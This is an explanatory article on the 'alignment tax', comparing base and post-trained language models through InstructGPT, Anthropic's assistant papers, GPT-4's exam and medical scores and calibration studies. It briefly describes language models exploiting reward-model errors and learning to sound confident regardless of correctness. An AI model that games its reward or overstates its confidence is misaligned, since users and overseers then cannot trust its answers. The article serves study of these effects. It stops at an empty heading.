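# Base and post-trained models compared in developers' technical reports

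## What a before-and-after comparison of a language model measures

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers build the best-known assistants in two phases. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training covers everything afterwards and turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, works through problems and declines some requests. The scores in a developer's technical report are usually for the finished assistant, but some reports also give scores for the same model at an earlier stage of training. Comparing these scores is relevant to an old worry in AI safety that making a model safer also makes it less capable. Researchers call this loss of capability the alignment tax.

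Developers usually make several changes to a model between the two tests, and whether a pair of scores measures that tax depends on what those changes were.

### From base model to assistant

During pretraining, a language model adjusts its parameters to give more probability to the text that comes next, and the likely continuation of a question is not always an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, includes examples from GPT-3, the company's base model with 175 billion parameters. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories. When asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options and chose none of them. The researchers picked these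 prompts to show a contrast, and they note that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. Much of the ability was already there, but the bare question did not reliably bring it out. Testers use prompts, worked examples, sampling settings and tools to bring out such abilities, which is called elicitation.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest remedy. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model is trained to imitate them. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote the responses, and the training set had roughly 13,000 prompts.

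Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgements in place of demonstrations. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. The difference between its scores for two responses gives the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. An algorithm called PPO then adjusted the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. The reward model only approximates human opinion, and a language model can learn to exploit its errors, so the training also penalized moving too far from the SFT model.

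Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the reward model with a program that checks the language model's work. The language model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, the program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers use this method heavily for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

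Developers can use each of these methods for safety or for other purposes. SFT can use demonstrations of polite refusal, RLHF can use rankings by harmlessness, and *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models for safety with rewards that a program can verify. Readers therefore need to know a training stage's data and reward, not just its name, to tell whether it served safety, helpfulness or mathematics.

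### Defining the tax

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, give the definition in its plainest form. Take a model's score on some general evaluation before safety training, and subtract its score on the same evaluation afterwards:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

A positive result is a loss and a negative result is a gain. Definitions of the tax vary somewhat. *SAVeR²* counts a gain as no tax, while *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from the AI safety community, starts from a much broader definition that includes any extra cost of building an aligned system, including research and development effort. The score can be almost anything, such as accuracy on an exam or calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right). One can also express a loss as a compute multiple,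 the factor by which training compute would have to grow to make up the loss.

In the definition, "before safety training" refers to the model just before that stage, when it may already have had other post-training. Suppose a base model scores 60 on a reasoning test. The developer trains it on checkable mathematics problems, which raises the score to 68, and then gives it safety training, which lowers the score to 65. The developer publishes only the base model's 60 and the released model's 65. A reader who treats the base model as the "before" finds a gain of 5 points and concludes that safety training left the score unchanged or even raised it, when the tax was actually 3 points.

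The published pair cannot reveal this, because a net gain of 5 fits a gain of 8 and a loss of 3 just as well as it fits a gain of 20 and a loss of 15. Nor does the net figure track the safety training. Had the mathematics training added only 2 points, the same safety step with the same cost would have produced a net loss of 1. (The example also assumes that the two effects simply add up. Safety training might cost less on a model that had skipped the mathematics, and then there is no single tax to find, only a tax at a given point in a given recipe.)

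The definition is easy to state but hard to apply. Sun and colleagues, who wrote it, label the starting point in their formula "pre-trained", but their experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, two open models whose developers had already turned them into assistants. They therefore measure the loss from additional safety training, which is reasonable to measure but is not the loss from all the safety training in a released model.

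A base model may already have had some of the training whose effect the comparison is meant to measure. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic alignment data to the pretraining mix, with what it calls a marginal effect on general capabilities. Where a developer does this, some of the safety training takes place before the base model is tested. Pretraining can also include material related to capability tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that GPT-4's pretraining mix included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems on which OpenAI then tested the model.

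### Four comparisons that developers publish

The most familiar comparison is between the base model and the released model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 on multiple-choice exam questions. It measures the combined effect of post-training and does not isolate any single step. It is also the comparison most sensitive to differences in elicitation, since a base model often needs a few worked examples in the prompt before it will answer in the required form, and an assistant often does not. Part of any gain may therefore come from the released model being more likely to answer in that form when asked.

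Some developers save the model after each training stage and test every saved version. Comparing consecutive versions isolates the effect of the training between them. If that stage used only safety data, the difference is the alignment tax, as defined above, at that point in the sequence. In practice, a stage often mixes safety data with data for helpfulness, coding and other purposes, so the difference reflects the effect of the whole mixture.

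A more experimental approach is to train several copies of a model by the same recipe and vary the amount of safety data. This isolates the effect of adding more of that data, which is close to what a developer wants to know when deciding how much to use. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) varied the share of harmlessness data from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They held the total at 42,000 comparisons, so that copies with more harmlessness data did not have more data overall. Copies trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did significantly worse than chance at judging the other quality. Raising the weight on harmlessness tenfold affected larger models less, reducing accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model of 13 million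 parameters and by 1.5% in one of 52 billion. These were preference models, Anthropic's name for reward models, so the experiment shows a conflict between two kinds of human judgement, not a loss of ability in an assistant.

The remaining comparison is between the released model and a helpful-only model, a variant that goes through post-training without the harmlessness part. It isolates the effect of harmlessness training if the developer otherwise built both models the same way. Bai and colleagues trained such pairs and had crowdworkers compare them. The helpful-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful responses, and the models trained to be both helpful and harmless remained very helpful. Of the four designs, this one comes closest to the definition of the tax for a complete assistant. However, the released model may score lower on a test with sensitive questions because it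 refuses, and a refusal doesn't show that it couldn't have answered.

### How the idea took shape

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, also from Anthropic, described a concern that alignment might impose a "tax" on performance. They tested this without any RLHF by running each model with and without a 4,600-word prompt, made up of fourteen sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models worse and the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, with no strong dependence on model size. But formatting details changed the Lambada scores much more than the prompt did, so a difference of a point or two between "before" and "after"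 can easily come from how the question was laid out.

InstructGPT followed in March 2022 and became the best-known example of an alignment tax, the term Ouyang and colleagues used for the model's drop below GPT-3 on several public language benchmarks after RLHF. They published scores for four versions of each model: GPT-3, the SFT model, the model after RLHF ("PPO"), and a model trained with RLHF modified to reduce this drop ("PPO-ptx"). The table shows selected scores for the largest size. "Few-shot" prompts contained worked examples, and "zero-shot" prompts did not.

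| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, reasoning over paragraphs (F1) | few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP | zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
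| HellaSwag, everyday situations (% correct) | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, inference from a passage (% correct) | few-shot | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Plain RLHF caused large losses on some benchmarks, including nearly 18 points on few-shot SQuADv2. RTE scores improved at every step, but RTE has only 277 questions, so a change of a few points means little. Which stage lowered scores more depends on the prompt. On DROP with worked examples, SFT did not lower the score and reinforcement learning lowered it by 8 points. Without worked examples, SFT lowered it by almost 12 points and reinforcement learning by fewer than 3. The table is unusually full but does not separate the stages exactly, because its SFT models went through the demonstrations sixteen times, whereas reinforcement learning started from a variant that had gone through them twice, with some pretraining data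 mixed in.

PPO-ptx reduces these drops in score by continuing some pretraining during RLHF. It adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text. A coefficient sets the term's strength, and a value of 27.8 worked well across all three model sizes. In the few-shot setting, PPO-ptx recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and HellaSwag and most of it on DROP and translation, but the zero-shot DROP score barely changed. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a heavier penalty for moving away from the original model, but on the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, even a hundred times the default penalty did not restore the scores. The extra pretraining data in PPO-ptx doubled the training time, which counts as part of the tax on the wider definition.

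Contractors preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT model to that of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a well-chosen prompt. OpenAI suggested that post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and noted that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. If this is right, a higher score after post-training is often weak evidence that the model has learned anything new.

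InstructGPT is the standard citation for the alignment tax, but it contains very little safety training in the present sense. The contractors put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and the researchers let the model comply with harmful requests, leaving refusals to later work. The regressions in the table therefore result from teaching a model to follow instructions.

Anthropic's assistant paper of April 2022 did include harmlessness, and it reported the opposite result for large models. Bai and colleagues tested models of many sizes on general knowledge, science questions, story completion and trivia. Small models performed much worse after alignment training, a loss the paper calls a severe alignment tax. Except on TriviaQA, a test of recalled facts, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than their base versions zero-shot and about the same few-shot.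 Bai and colleagues called this an "alignment bonus" and answered the question of whether alignment training compromises capability with "an almost-categorical no".

That answer claims more than the evidence supports. The benchmark averages compare plain language models with models trained to be both helpful and harmless, so they combine the effect of harmlessness training with the effect of everything else, and a gain from learning to be helpful could hide a loss from learning to refuse. The gain also appears where the prompt had no worked examples and mostly disappears where it had some, as one would expect if post-training elicited abilities that worked examples also elicit. The programming results fit this explanation too. RLHF raised the 52-billion-parameter code model's score on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, but the base code model scored slightly higher when given a suitable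 prompt. For the small models, Bai and colleagues say the contrast may be partly due to their data, which they had collected with 52-billion-parameter models. They also found that their multiple-choice format helped large models and hurt small ones.

Later results differ by training stage and by task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after RLHF. It also cites a reasoning model that lost more general ability as its developers made it safer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, links the trade-off to particular training and evaluation protocols and finds no reason to assume a loss in advance.

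## GPT-4's exam scores before and after human-feedback training

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and an appendix to its technical report compares the model before and after RLHF. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to both versions. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially change what the base model can do.

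GPT-4's post-training included a good deal of safety training, unlike InstructGPT's. OpenAI added safety-related prompts to the RLHF data and used GPT-4 as a classifier that rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. The exam comparison therefore includes any loss in scores from safety training, combined with the effects of the rest of post-training.

### How OpenAI ran the exams

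OpenAI used recent official past exams where it could find them and otherwise used practice exams from study guides it bought. It developed its prompts on one set of exams, then ran a held-out set once for the final score, so that it could not tune the prompts to the questions used for that score.

Each prompt began with worked examples from a similar exam, with explanations and answers. These examples showed the base model what form its answer should take. The model then wrote an explanation for the new question and chose a letter. OpenAI sampled one explanation per question at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word. At 0, the model always picks the most probable word, and at 0.3 it usually does, so a second run would have given somewhat different explanations and, on some questions, different answers.

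OpenAI used two methods to get multiple-choice answers from the model's explanations. On most exams, it took the answer letter directly from the explanation. On others, including the SAT, the GRE and AP Chemistry, it gave the explanation back to the model and had it pick a letter in a separate step at temperature 0. OpenAI attributed the difference to mismatched code that it noticed after testing, and thought the effect was minimal. The inconsistency has little effect on the comparison between the base and post-trained models if both went through the same procedure on any given exam. But it makes the exams harder to compare with each other, because a model that reasons correctly without clearly stating a letter loses the mark under the first method and can still earn it under the second.

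Many of these exams also have essays or written problems. OpenAI left those out of the comparison because its method of sampling long answers probably favours a model that follows instructions. This makes the comparison a better measure of what the two models know, but it also removes the questions where post-training probably helped most.

### The individual exams

The two averages are nearly equal, but individual scores changed a lot. The table below lists about half of the 28 exams. AP exams cover university-level courses taught in American high schools, the AMC 10 and AMC 12 are school mathematics contests, and MKSAP is a self-test for doctors.

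| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Base model (%) | After RLHF (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3 | 71.7 | +13.4 |
| AMC 12 | 20.0 | 32.0 | +12.0 |
| US National Chemistry Olympiad, local section | 51.7 | 63.3 | +11.6 |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 | +10.0 |
| AP Physics 2 | 62.2 | 71.1 | +8.9 |
| LSAT | 67.0 | 72.0 | +5.0 |
| AP US History | 89.1 | 87.3 | −1.8 |
| MKSAP | 77.9 | 74.7 | −3.2 |
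| AMC 10 | 28.0 | 24.0 | −4.0 |
| SAT Math | 91.4 | 86.2 | −5.2 |
| SAT Writing | 90.9 | 84.1 | −6.8 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7 | 57.8 | −8.9 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0 | 76.7 | −13.3 |
| Average of all 28 exams | 73.7 | 74.0 | +0.3 |

Thirteen scores rose and fifteen fell. It is tempting to conclude that RLHF made GPT-4 better at chemistry and worse at economics, but most of these exams are short. The GRE's quantitative part has 40 questions, so its gain of 10 points is four questions. The AMC 12 has 25 questions, and its gain of 12 points is three. (The base model's 20% on the AMC 12 is also what random guessing would give, since each question has five options.)

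A net gain of four questions is weak evidence of a difference between the two models. Even if only four answers changed, all from wrong to right, the result could easily be chance, because four changes that were each equally likely to go either way would all go the same way one time in eight. More than four answers probably changed, with some going in each direction, which makes the evidence weaker. The largest changes in the table, on AP Chemistry and AP Microeconomics, are each eight questions out of 60, which is harder to attribute to chance. But if 14 answers improved and 6 got worse, the net gain would also be eight, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. With 28 exams, one should expect a few results like that.

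The changes don't follow a clear pattern by subject either. Among the mathematics exams, scores rose on the AMC 12 and GRE Quantitative but fell on the AMC 10, SAT Math and AP Calculus. The AMC 10 and AMC 12 belong to the same competition and test similar material, so a real effect on mathematical ability should have moved both scores in the same direction.

On the eight exams where the base model scored 90% or more, six scores fell after RLHF, and the average change for the group was −3.2 points. On the seven exams where it scored 60% or less, five scores rose, and the average change was +5.9 points. Noise alone would produce a similar pattern, because very high scores usually reflect some good luck and very low scores some bad luck, and that luck tends not to repeat on a second test. RLHF might also help more on hard questions, for instance by making the written explanations more careful.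 OpenAI could have distinguished between these two causes by running each exam several times, but the appendix gives only one score per model and exam.

### How precise the average is

OpenAI published no margin of error for its two averages. The published scores are enough for a rough one, although the calculation here is not OpenAI's. Take the change on each of the 28 exams. The mean change is 0.3 points and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the changes spread around that mean, is about 6.8 points. Dividing by the square root of the number of exams gives the standard error, the typical amount by which chance would move the mean:

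standard error = 6.76 / √28 ≈ 1.28 points

95% interval = 0.3 ± 2.05 × 1.28 ≈ −2.3 to +2.9 points

(The multiplier is 2.05 because there are only 28 exams. With a very large number it would be 1.96.)

The best guess is therefore that post-training left exam scores about the same. But the data also fit a loss of 2.3 points or a gain of 2.9, and near the top of a model's range a couple of points can represent a good deal of training compute. It is fair to say that scores did not change substantially, but the data do not rule out an "alignment tax", and how much of any change came from safety training is a separate question.

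The interval depends on three assumptions. It gives every exam the same weight, so the 25 questions of the AMC 12 count as much as the roughly 100 of the LSAT. It treats the 28 exams as a sample from a wider collection of exams that one might care about. It also treats them as independent, which they aren't quite. Scores fell on both AP Macroeconomics and AP Microeconomics and on all three SAT parts, and rose on all three sommelier exams. If related exams tend to move together, the 28 exams provide fewer than 28 separate pieces of evidence, and the true interval is wider.

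A spread of 6.8 points is also close to what chance would produce. Suppose that one model is right and the other wrong on one in five questions of a 55-question exam. If neither model is better, the difference between their scores will still have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Post-training may have helped in some subjects and hurt in others, but exams of this length would mostly be too short to show such effects.

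Some exam questions may have been in GPT-4's pretraining data, which would inflate its scores. This common problem matters less when comparing GPT-4 before and after human-feedback training. Both versions share the same pretraining, so leaked questions should inflate both scores and have little effect on the difference between them.

### Comparisons elsewhere in the GPT-4 report

The appendix is necessary partly because the main results come from two versions of the model. OpenAI used the RLHF model for its main table of exams, which includes the well-known bar exam result in the top 10% of test takers. It used the base model for its table of academic benchmarks, which includes 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Readers may assume that both tables describe the same model. Neither table compares the two versions, so readers can't tell from the MMLU score whether the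 released GPT-4 did better or worse on that test than its base model.

TruthfulQA is an exception. Its questions invite popular misconceptions, and each comes with false answers that sound likely because people often repeat them, so a model trained to predict text has some reason to choose them. OpenAI wrote on its *GPT-4* launch page that the base model was only slightly better at this test than GPT-3.5, the earlier model behind ChatGPT, and that a large gap opened after RLHF. OpenAI had applied the same process to GPT-3.5, so GPT-4 apparently improved more from it.

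OpenAI trained GPT-4 directly to make fewer false statements. It describes one procedure for this in GPT-4's system card, a developer's published account of a model's capabilities, safety tests and risks. GPT-4 listed the false statements in one of its own responses and wrote a new response without them. It then checked the new response and, if it still found errors, tried again up to five times. The original and corrected responses became a comparison pair for training the reward model. OpenAI reports that its measures against false statements raised accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA from 30% for "an earlier version" to around 60%. It does not identify that version as the base model, so the gain of about 30 points does not measure the effect of post-training as a whole.

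The gain on TruthfulQA is compatible with the flat exam average, because post-training can change which answer a model tends to give without adding any knowledge. On an exam, the worked examples direct both models toward the answer an examiner would mark correct. On TruthfulQA, a base model may be able to produce the right answer but still give the common saying, because the saying usually follows such a question.

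The report's headline safety figures compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, not with GPT-4's own base model. OpenAI says that GPT-4 is 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that it follows company policy on sensitive requests, such as those about self-harm, 29% more often. The launch page also says GPT-4 scores 40% higher than GPT-3.5 on the company's internal factuality tests. GPT-3.5 is a separate model with its own pretraining, so these differences reflect better pretraining as well as better safety training. Because the exam comparison is between GPT-4's base model and its released version, it can't be combined with the safety figures to calculate how much exam performance GPT-4 lost for a given improvement in safety.

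### Medical questions, where the base model did better

In the same month, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) reported in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* that the base model did 3-5% better than the released version on 14 sets of medical questions. Four of the five authors worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and a major investor, and the fifth worked at OpenAI. The study is therefore not independent, although neither company had an obvious reason to exaggerate a drop in the performance of a product they were both selling.

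Two of the sets, with 2,173 and 376 questions, came from official practice material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass in three steps. Four sets were versions of MedQA, a collection of licensing questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The others were MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams; PubMedQA, which asks for a yes, no or maybe about biomedical research; and six medical subjects from MMLU.

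Nori and colleagues kept the prompts as simple as possible. The base model received a line announcing multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, then the question and its options, and then the word "Answer" followed by an opening bracket, so that it would produce a letter next. The released model received nearly the same text laid out as a conversation. Neither model wrote an explanation before answering. The researchers also raised the probability of the valid letters enough that the models would produce nothing else. Refusals therefore cannot explain a lower score after safety training.

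OpenAI ran each set of exam questions without worked examples and again with five examples drawn at random from the same set. The table shows some of the results, as percentages correct.

| Question set | Base, five examples | Released, five examples | Base, no examples | Released, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE self-assessment, Step 1 | 86.72 | 85.21 | 85.38 | 83.46 |
| USMLE self-assessment, Step 2 | 91.50 | 89.50 | 90.62 | 84.75 |
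| USMLE sample exam, Step 1 | 85.71 | 85.71 | 84.87 | 80.67 |
| MedQA, United States, five options | 82.25 | 78.63 | 81.38 | 74.71 |
| MedQA, mainland China | 78.63 | 75.31 | 74.34 | 71.07 |
| MedMCQA | 73.66 | 72.36 | 73.42 | 69.52 |
| PubMedQA | 77.40 | 74.40 | 80.40 | 75.20 |
| MMLU, college medicine | 80.92 | 76.30 | 80.35 | 76.88 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 92.65 | 93.75 | 93.75 | 93.01 |

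Counting the three steps of each USMLE set separately gives 36 comparisons. The base model scores higher in 34, the released model scores higher in one, and one is a tie. Weighting the 14 sets equally gives an average gap of about 3.5 points without examples and 2.8 points with five, so the "3-5%" figure is slightly too high for the five-example case.

Several of these sets are much larger than OpenAI's exams, and chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. The mainland China version of MedQA has 3,426 questions. If the two models differed on one question in five, as in the earlier illustration, chance would typically move the difference by less than 1 point, but the actual gap was 3.3 points.

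Memorization doesn't explain the result well either. A base model could conceivably do better on public question sets because it saw them in pretraining and can continue them word for word, an ability that post-training might disrupt. Nori and colleagues tested for this by giving the released GPT-4 the first half of a question and checking whether it could reproduce the rest. They found no sign of memorization for the paywalled USMLE material, where the base model also scored higher. Their method can confirm memorization, but a negative result doesn't rule it out.

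### Why the two results can both be true

OpenAI's average covers so many subjects that a loss in medicine would barely show in it. On MKSAP, the only medical exam in OpenAI's set, GPT-4 lost 3.2 points after RLHF, about the same loss that Nori and colleagues found. A single score could easily be noise, but the two studies' results on medicine are consistent.

The prompts also differed. OpenAI let both models write an explanation before choosing a letter, while Nori and colleagues asked for the letter immediately. Giving the letter immediately is similar to what a base model does in pretraining, since its training text would have included many exam papers with answer keys. An assistant has learned to give longer answers, so it may lose more accuracy when it has to skip the explanation. OpenAI's calibration plots also show that post-training changed the probabilities GPT-4 assigns to answer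 letters, and an immediate answer depends on those probabilities alone.

There is some evidence against this second explanation. Nori and colleagues also asked the released model to think step by step before answering questions on the USMLE sample exam, and it did no better. If the model had lost marks because it answered without first writing out its reasoning, this prompt should have recovered some of them. However, they tried only a basic version of the prompt and note that a different one might work better. They also report no such test for the base model, so the gap between the two could have changed even if the released model's score did not.

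The results with worked examples suggest a smaller effect of elicitation. Across the six USMLE steps, the average gap between the base and released models was 4.1 points without examples and 1.5 points with five. The examples helped the released model more, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. A large part of the apparent loss on this exam was therefore knowledge that the released model still had but did not use without examples. On the other twelve sets, the gap shrank much less, from about 3.5 points to 3.0.

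That leaves a loss of perhaps 1 to 3 points on medical questions with worked examples, which is hard to dismiss as noise on the larger sets. A loss of that size would also be consistent with OpenAI's exam average, since that average is imprecise and covers few medical exams. Measuring how much of the loss depends on the prompt would require running both models on the same medical questions with and without explanations. OpenAI controlled access to the base model, so few people outside the company and its partner could have run this test.

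Nori and colleagues suggest that orienting the base model toward "safety and instruction-following" affected its medical scores. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of safety training from that of instruction-following training, and either could account for the whole drop in scores.

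## Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI also tested GPT-4's calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, so a user can tell which answers to check. GPT-4's base model was close to this standard, but the post-trained model was well short of it. Exam scores count right answers regardless of confidence, so a model can keep its score while its confidence becomes a worse guide to its mistakes, as appears to have happened with GPT-4.

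### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

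| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 20 | 40% | 45% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| Medium confidence | 30 | 65% | 60% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| High confidence | 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |

The last column adds up to 10 percentage points, which is an ECE of 0.10. Most of the error comes from the high-confidence bin, where the model is overconfident.

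A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong. The model in this example got 67 of the 100 questions right. If it had reported 67% confidence on every question, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would have been the same for the 33 wrong answers as for the right ones.

Testers also measure a model's confidence in different ways. On a multiple-choice question, they can read the probability the model assigns to each answer letter. They can instead sample many answers and count how often the model gives the same one, or ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. These methods can give very different results for the same model, and a harder test leaves more room for overconfidence, so ECEs from different studies are hard to compare.

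### Why training affects confidence

Pretraining penalizes a model according to the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Take a question where the model gives one answer probability p and the alternative 1 − p, and suppose the first answer is right in a fraction q of such cases. The average penalty is:

loss = −q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

Expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the probability a model gives to answers matches how often they are right. If the model gives 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time, the loss is 0.696, and lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. Pretraining therefore favours calibrated probabilities, even without an explicit calibration objective.

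Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument to whole answers, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same answer. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its confidence levels, such as turning every 70% into 60%, would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. For whole answers, such an improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. The assumption is plausible but unproven, and so far they have only partial proofs for this last step.

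Reinforcement learning from a reward model does not similarly favor calibrated probabilities. If a model gives an answer with reward r₁ with probability p, and otherwise gives one with reward r₂, its average reward is p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₂. Because this is linear in p, the average is highest when all the probability is on the better-rewarded answer, even if the difference in reward is tiny.

In practice, RLHF also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, which prevents this extreme. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, give the formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty:

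new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two answers, the reward model scores the first one point higher, and β is 0.5. The odds of the first answer rise from 1.5 to about 11, so the model's confidence in it goes from 60% to 92%. If the reward model's scores track correctness well, accuracy may rise too. If they reflect only style, the trained model is 92% confident in answers that are still right 60% of the time.

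Reward models can also favour confident language directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a response and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when human judges had rejected the response. A model trained on such a reward learns to express high confidence whether or not it is right.

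### GPT-4's calibration plots

OpenAI plotted calibration for the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU questions. It used the probabilities each model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D as the measure of confidence, sorted them into bins, and plotted each bin's accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model would have every bin on the diagonal. The base model's bins are close to the diagonal and the post-trained model's are well off it, and OpenAI concluded that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

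The plots cover all four options for each question. Since one option in four is correct and the four probabilities add up to roughly 100%, average confidence and average accuracy are both about 25% for any model. So if the post-trained model is overconfident in the options it rates most likely, it must be underconfident in the others.

This comparison is cleaner than many in the GPT-4 report because it uses the same questions and the same source of confidence for both models. Like the exam comparison, it covers post-training as a whole. It also tests probabilities that most users never see. ChatGPT users see a written answer, and its wording may suggest more or less confidence than the probabilities do.

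### Repeating the test on open models

Researchers can compare calibration before and after post-training on any model whose developer releases both the base and post-trained versions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six such pairs on MMLU questions. They also tested whether calibration worsened because of the training or because of the chat template, the fixed layout that marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. They ran each post-trained model twice, once with a plain prompt like the base model's and once with its chat template.

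| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, post-trained with template (%) | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained with plain prompt | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
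| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarize the effect of post-training as a 3.7% gain in accuracy and a 13.1% increase in ECE, where both figures are percentage points. With the plain prompt, average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 71.8%, and average ECE roughly tripled from 0.062 to 0.193. The template raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

Most of the calibration loss therefore comes from the training, not the layout, but its size varies greatly between models. With the plain prompt, ECE rose by about 2 points for the larger Llama model and by 32 for the smaller Gemma model. Without that Gemma model, the average increase would be about 9 points instead of 13. The developers used different post-training recipes, and the Llama results suggest that a model can become a much better assistant with only a modest loss of calibration.

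Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, report even larger losses of calibration on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question. Across seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models, ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07 before post-training and between 0.33 and 0.66 afterwards. Accuracy rose in three models and fell in four. After post-training, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model answered 39.8% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.53, which implies an average confidence of about 93%.

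Both studies use answer letters, but people rarely ask assistants for a letter. Nakkiran and colleagues tested open-ended questions instead, in over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the largest group's answer as the model's answer, and that group's share of the 50 as the model's confidence. For example, if 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's answer is Paris with 70% confidence.

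Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

Reasoning before answering also disrupted calibration in mathematics, even in base models. On school mathematics problems, base models became underconfident: their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples. This fits the theory, since a model that has to work out a problem can't predict its final answer in advance. If a before-and-after comparison has the base model answer directly and the post-trained model reason first, a difference in calibration may be due to the reasoning and not the training.

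### Which stage does the damage

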